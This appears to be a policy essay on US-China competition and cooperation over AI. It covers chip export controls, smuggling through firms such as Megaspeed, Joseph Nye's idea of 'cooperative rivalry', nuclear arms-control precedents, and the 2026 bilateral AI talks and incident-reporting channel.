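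Trump's second term partly tested the alternative of keeping China dependent. Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, to comply with tighter limits Washington set in October 2023. The H20 was very good at running finished models, and in April 2025 the administration began to require licenses to sell it there, which it expected to refuse. Trump then reversed this decision. American officials said selling such chips would keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. According to Triolo, Beijing reacted badly and probably told Chinese companies not to buy the H20. A government that knows its rival wants to keep it dependent has good reason to refuse the offer. The critics are probably right that controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency, but sales would not necessarily stop it.

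### Smuggling and the case for wider controls

Other critics think narrow controls are too easy to evade. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled" with Nvidia chips inside them. Huang also said Nvidia had complied with the export rules, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang had not acknowledged the smuggling before.

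Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes how Megaspeed got its chips. In October 2023 the United States banned sales of AI chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. About three weeks later, a newly created Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It ended the year with only $5.7 million in cash, but it obtained a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Suppliers could ship the chips without a license because Megaspeed was not formally a Chinese company. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

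Huang did not tell the senators how many chips Megaspeed had received, and McGuire considers that number the most important open question. If it is large, China's recent models may have relied heavily on American chips, so their success would be weak evidence that the controls do not matter.

McGuire wants stronger controls, and the committee's leaders from both parties agreed that the leaks had to stop. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nye had rejected this kind of goal at Aspen. But one can reject it and still want to stop smuggling, because even narrow controls protect very little if nobody enforces them.

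During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee known as CoCom, set up in 1949, to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that the committee's list kept growing, partly because officials moved from banning products to banning the know-how behind them, which civilian industry also used. A longer list was harder to enforce and gave allies more reason to cheat. In 1987 American analysts found that Soviet submarines had unusually quiet propellers, and investigators learned that a Japanese and a Norwegian company had sold the Soviets the machinery to make them. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. But the study attributes much of the Soviet lag to an economy that could not make good use of the technology it obtained. Chinese companies can make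 good use of such technology, so China should gain more from each leak.

### How far the yard has grown

The American controls have grown much as CoCom's did. The Commerce Department tightened them in October 2023 and December 2024 and, by Triolo's count, has added more than a thousand Chinese firms to its restricted list since 2022. In 2025 it issued an Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. The government then suspended the rule until November 9, 2026, as part of trade talks with China, according to Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026). Geoffrey Gertz had predicted something like this in CNAS's *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024). He thought Biden could not transform technology competition without upsetting the world economy, as he was trying to do, and that Trump would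 use Biden's tools with less restraint.

However, Gertz's prediction has been only half right. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the 2022 measure of computing speed, more than three times the original limit. The government attached strict conditions, and by late February 2026 it had not approved any shipments. Trump has treated the limit as something to bargain over, although Sullivan had presented it as a matter of security alone.

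The metaphor also tends to blur two kinds of growth. The yard grows when the government restricts more technologies, and the fence gets longer when the government closes ways around existing restrictions. For example, in January 2026 American law still did not treat cloud access to chips as an export, so a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not buy. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 that month to let the government regulate such access, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). On November 16 the administration issued a rule that bars Chinese companies from renting large quantities of restricted chips and requires licenses for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

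That rule lengthens the fence without adding much to the yard, which is compatible with what Nye said. The MATCH Act, which McGuire expects Congress to pass by the end of 2026, would ban the export of all ASML's immersion lithography machines to China. This would enlarge the yard, since factories use these machines to make ordinary chips as well as advanced ones. One can't tell from Nye's principle whether it would go too far. Longer fences also burden the Asian countries whose cooperation he valued most.

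### China's own controls

On October 16, 2026, China's government proposed adding 40 technologies to its own list of export controls, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, the bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defense or core government functions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft also covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but that foreigners could still use Chinese models through an online programming interface.

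The Chinese government called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Even so, the situation has changed since 2024, when Nye discussed only American controls and was concerned with what China lacked. China now has AI technology that it considers worth keeping from others. The controls would give China much less leverage than its rare earths do, because American companies have leading models of their own and do not depend on Chinese ones.

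## Cooperative rivalry and shared AI risks

Nye thought American policy toward China had to combine competition over chips and AI with cooperation on problems that neither country can solve alone. He called this "cooperative rivalry."

### Why Nye did not call it a cold war

In *The Cooperative Rivalry of US-China Relations*, Nye (2018) recalled that people in Beijing often asked him that October whether Vice President Pence had declared a new Cold War in a harsh speech. He told them that relations had entered a new phase but that the Cold War comparison was misleading.

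Nye divided US-China relations since the Korean War into four phases. The first was about 20 years of hostility. After President Nixon visited China in 1972, the two countries cooperated to a limited extent against the Soviet Union. When the Cold War ended, the United States turned to economic engagement and helped China join the World Trade Organization. Nye dated the fourth phase, great-power rivalry, from 2017, when the Trump administration's National Security Strategy named China and Russia as America's main adversaries. He blamed Xi as well as Trump, because Xi had dropped Deng Xiaoping's policy of keeping a low profile abroad and had ended presidential term limits.

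Nye later used this history to argue that the rivalry need not be permanent. In *Not destined for war*, Nye (2023) rejected the term "enduring rivalry" because Chinese and American soldiers had killed each other in the 1950s, yet their governments worked closely together in the 1970s. But much of that change came from a shared fear of the Soviet Union, and the two countries lost that reason to cooperate when it collapsed. A friendlier fifth phase would need a new reason, and dangers such as climate change may not unite governments as well as a common enemy does.

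Nye also argued that neither country threatened the other's existence. In his view, China was not about to invade the United States and could not push American forces out of the Western Pacific, since Japan hosted 50,000 of them and paid nearly three-quarters of the cost of hosting them. In 2023 he made an exception for the risk that the two countries might blunder into a major war.

Nye accepted the phrase "cold war" if it meant only a long and intense competition. He thought the comparison with the Soviet Union failed because Americans had almost no trade or social contact with the Soviets, while more than 350,000 Chinese students were in the United States in 2018. He also rejected containment, telling Chau that the United States should use its alliances to deter Chinese bullying, but that "we're not trying to stop Chinese growth." Chinese officials may find this distinction hard to see,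 since the chip controls he accepted hold back one of China's most important industries.

Kevin Rudd's "managed strategic competition" is much closer to Nye's idea. Rudd wanted the two governments to make their red lines clear to each other, compete openly within them, and cooperate where their interests overlap. In *Soft power key for Sino-US relations*, Nye (2023) offered "managed competition" as another name for the relationship he had in mind. They differed in emphasis, because Rudd began with preventing war, while Nye wanted American strategy to give equal weight to cooperation and rivalry.

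### Power over and power with

Nye wrote in 2018 that American security would require "power with China, not just over China." Power over another country means getting one's way against it, as the United States tries to do with tariffs and export controls, while power with it means reaching a goal that needs its help. In 2020 Nye gave the example that the United States benefits if China emits less carbon dioxide or improves its public health system, so the United States can gain when China becomes more capable.

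*The logic of US–China competition* (Nye, 2021) explained that the need for help depends on the problem. The US Navy can do much of the work of keeping sea lanes open by itself. But military force cannot stop viruses or greenhouse gases, so American leadership cannot provide public goods such as protection from pandemics and climate change without help from others. This was also Nye's answer to the Kindleberger Trap, since China's contribution matters even if the United States leads.

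One objection is that China could demand concessions elsewhere, such as over Taiwan, in return for its help on climate. Nye replied that China would lose too much if the Himalayan glaciers melted or Shanghai flooded. He was too confident. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks with the United States to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the two countries did not agree to resume them until November. China's interest in a stable climate brought it back to the talks but did not prevent the suspension.

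### From climate to AI

Nye brought AI into this argument by quoting Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy who writes about the risks of new technology. Danzig argued that modern technologies are global in their consequences as well as their distribution. He warned that pathogens, AI systems, computer viruses and radiation that others might accidentally release "could become as much our problem as theirs." He called for agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties. Nye used the passage in 2020 and 2021.

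Danzig's point about accidents applies to AI, since a Chinese AI system that got out of control and spread through computer networks could damage American networks too. But Nye placed the quotation beside his argument about climate, and AI differs from climate. Lower Chinese emissions help everyone and do little to strengthen China's military, whereas better Chinese AI could endanger both countries and also give China power over the United States.

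Suppose an accident with a Chinese AI system would do the United States 1,000 units of harm, and an American safety method would cut the yearly chance of it from 2 percent to 1 percent. Giving China the method would then spare the United States an expected 10 units of harm a year. But if the method also made China's military AI more reliable, and this did the United States 15 units of harm a year, sharing it would leave the United States 5 units worse off each year.

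The second drawback depends on what the countries share. In *The National Insecurity of AI*, Allison gives a nuclear example where it was small. American engineers developed electronic locks that prevented anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the president's authorization. The United States had an interest in the Soviet Union having similar locks, because they made an unauthorized launch less likely without making the warheads more powerful. A warning about an AI accident also reduces danger and gives away little. Techniques that make AI systems follow instructions more reliably are a harder case, because armies also want reliable systems.

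The two countries also share an interest in keeping AI away from terrorists. In his August 2024 column for Arab News, Nye cited a RAND estimate that someone could recreate a virus similar to smallpox for as little as $100,000, while developing a complex vaccine can cost over $1 billion. But Nye noted that countries agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 partly because they expected the weapons to harm the side that used them. He thought synthetic biology might make it possible to target one group and spare another. If so, one of the two countries could use as a weapon what is now a danger to both.

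### Channels of contact

Nye told Chau that the two countries needed contact at three levels. Leaders had to meet because Xi held more power than any Chinese leader since Mao. Ministers had to meet because they carry out what leaders agree on. Students, tourists and scientists needed to keep traveling so that each country understood the other better. He thought people who work together on a common goal learn to trust each other, and that this trust may spread to other parts of the relationship.

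His best evidence came from public health. After the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, American and Chinese health authorities built contacts with each other, and the two countries worked together against Ebola in West Africa in 2014, according to an article in China-US Focus. But these contacts did not produce much cooperation when COVID-19 arrived during a trade war. Nye admitted that both countries had mishandled the pandemic. Contacts among experts seem to help much less when leaders do not want to cooperate.

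### Nuclear precedents

Nye reported "little optimism" about AI arms control at the Aspen Strategy Group's 2024 meeting, but he thought nuclear history suggested some ways forward. In 1968 countries agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which now has 191 members, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear programs to confirm that they are peaceful. In 1978, despite the Cold War, the leading nuclear suppliers agreed to restrain exports of their most sensitive facilities and know-how. Nye was then the State Department official in charge of this subject.

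These agreements mainly kept nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries, and did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building more of their own. Allison, who attended the same Aspen meeting, explains that the two could agree on this much because each would have liked to be the only nuclear power, but its second choice was for there to be only two. The closest equivalent for AI would be an agreement to keep the most dangerous models from terrorists and other governments, with no limit on what the United States and China develop themselves.

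Nye said there were "obvious differences" between AI and nuclear technology but did not list them. Allison considers the differences more important than the similarities. Governments invented nuclear weapons, owned them and employed the people who knew most about them. Private companies own the chips that train AI models, and they decide which models to train, which risks to accept and what to tell the public. Allison calls proposals to nationalize the leading American companies "sheer fantasy." He expects that, unless there is a catastrophe, the government will have no more success in limiting AI than it has had with social media.

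Private ownership makes an agreement harder to carry out, but not impossible. Export controls already limit which chips Nvidia may sell. The 1978 agreement is harder to copy for companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A nuclear supplier could refuse to sell a particular customer a sensitive plant, but anyone can download published weights. Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and others offered DeepSeek's R1 within weeks of its release in January 2025, and DeepSeek could not take the model back from anyone who had downloaded it.

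### The dispute over AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants arms control for two reasons. The first is that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record on arms control. The second is that China is behind in the best models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down.

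They also think nobody could verify compliance. An inspector can count missiles, but the same AI model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a phishing campaign at noon, with nothing visible changing. They add that Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" program of 1953, which offered other countries nuclear technology for peaceful use, sometimes helped their weapons programs. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, tools and know-how instead. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing these arguments about verification and Eisenhower's program.)

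The argument about cheating is strong against a treaty that limits how capable AI may become, because a secret violation could bring a large advantage. It is much weaker against a hotline or an exchange of testing methods, because neither would require the United States to hold back its own AI, so China would gain little by cheating. Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also depends on some of the monitoring that they say cannot work. To deny China chips, American officials have to know where the chips are, and a treaty could use the same information to limit large training runs. Dodge and Hochberg admit that some chips get past the current controls, which is a problem for both policies.

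Their claim that China is eager for arms control does not fit what happened under Biden. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that Chinese officials are inherently skeptical of American proposals to reduce risk. He spent more than a year negotiating with them over a single statement that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China was reluctant to separate itself from Russia, which had opposed similar language elsewhere.

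Sullivan agrees that AI is harder to verify than missiles and that its civilian and military uses are harder to tell apart. He notes that many competing companies develop it, that terrorists or the AI itself could pose the threat, and that experts disagree about how fast it will advance. He thinks these difficulties are reasons to start early. Nuclear arms control took years to design, and AI in the two militaries could set off a conflict that neither government wanted. His argument supports holding talks, but it does not show that they will lead to verifiable limits.

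Other supporters of talks ask for less. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the two countries to exchange technical practices on cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable AI without negotiating an agreement. They would keep export controls and the open release of models out of the talks. These limits would make talks easier but would rule out an AI version of the 1978 agreement. Writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition, which is very close to Nye's view.

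### What the two governments have done

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, the American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department's technology office, while the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the other delegation. MacCarthy and Schonander think this mismatch stalled the meeting, and they want both countries to send senior officials with technical experts. Sullivan says the meeting produced no significant results but identified risks that needed more work.

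Biden and Xi issued the statement on nuclear decisions in Lima in November 2024. The Geneva channel lapsed when Trump took office. The lapse shows one reason Nye had wanted contacts at several levels, because a channel that depends on a few officials can disappear when they leave.

Trump and Xi agreed to new government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). During that visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for a protocol to keep the most powerful models out of the hands of "non-state bad actors" (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). Bessent said that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. Dodge and Hochberg have a similar view of China's motives, but Bessent treated the American lead as a reason to talk.

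The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence," the name Trump prefers. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

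The incident channel is the kind of reporting system Danzig called for. In November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But as of November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two countries still have no treaty, and Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

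In the third week of November, the two governments both competed and cooperated. On Monday the Commerce Department issued its rule on renting and exporting AI chips. On Thursday Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC competition would not affect this agreement.

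Bessent first said the agreement covered "any military decisions" and then said it covered only "major" military actions. The difference matters because Nye doubted that a person could approve every decision. In his 2024 column, he noted that there is no time for human approval when a system is defending against incoming missiles. In Ukraine, Russian jamming had forced Ukrainian troops to program some devices to make the final decision to fire. Nye thought that in such cases people should set tight limits in advance on what a weapon may do. An agreement about major actions would avoid this problem but leave out many of the autonomous weapons that worried him.
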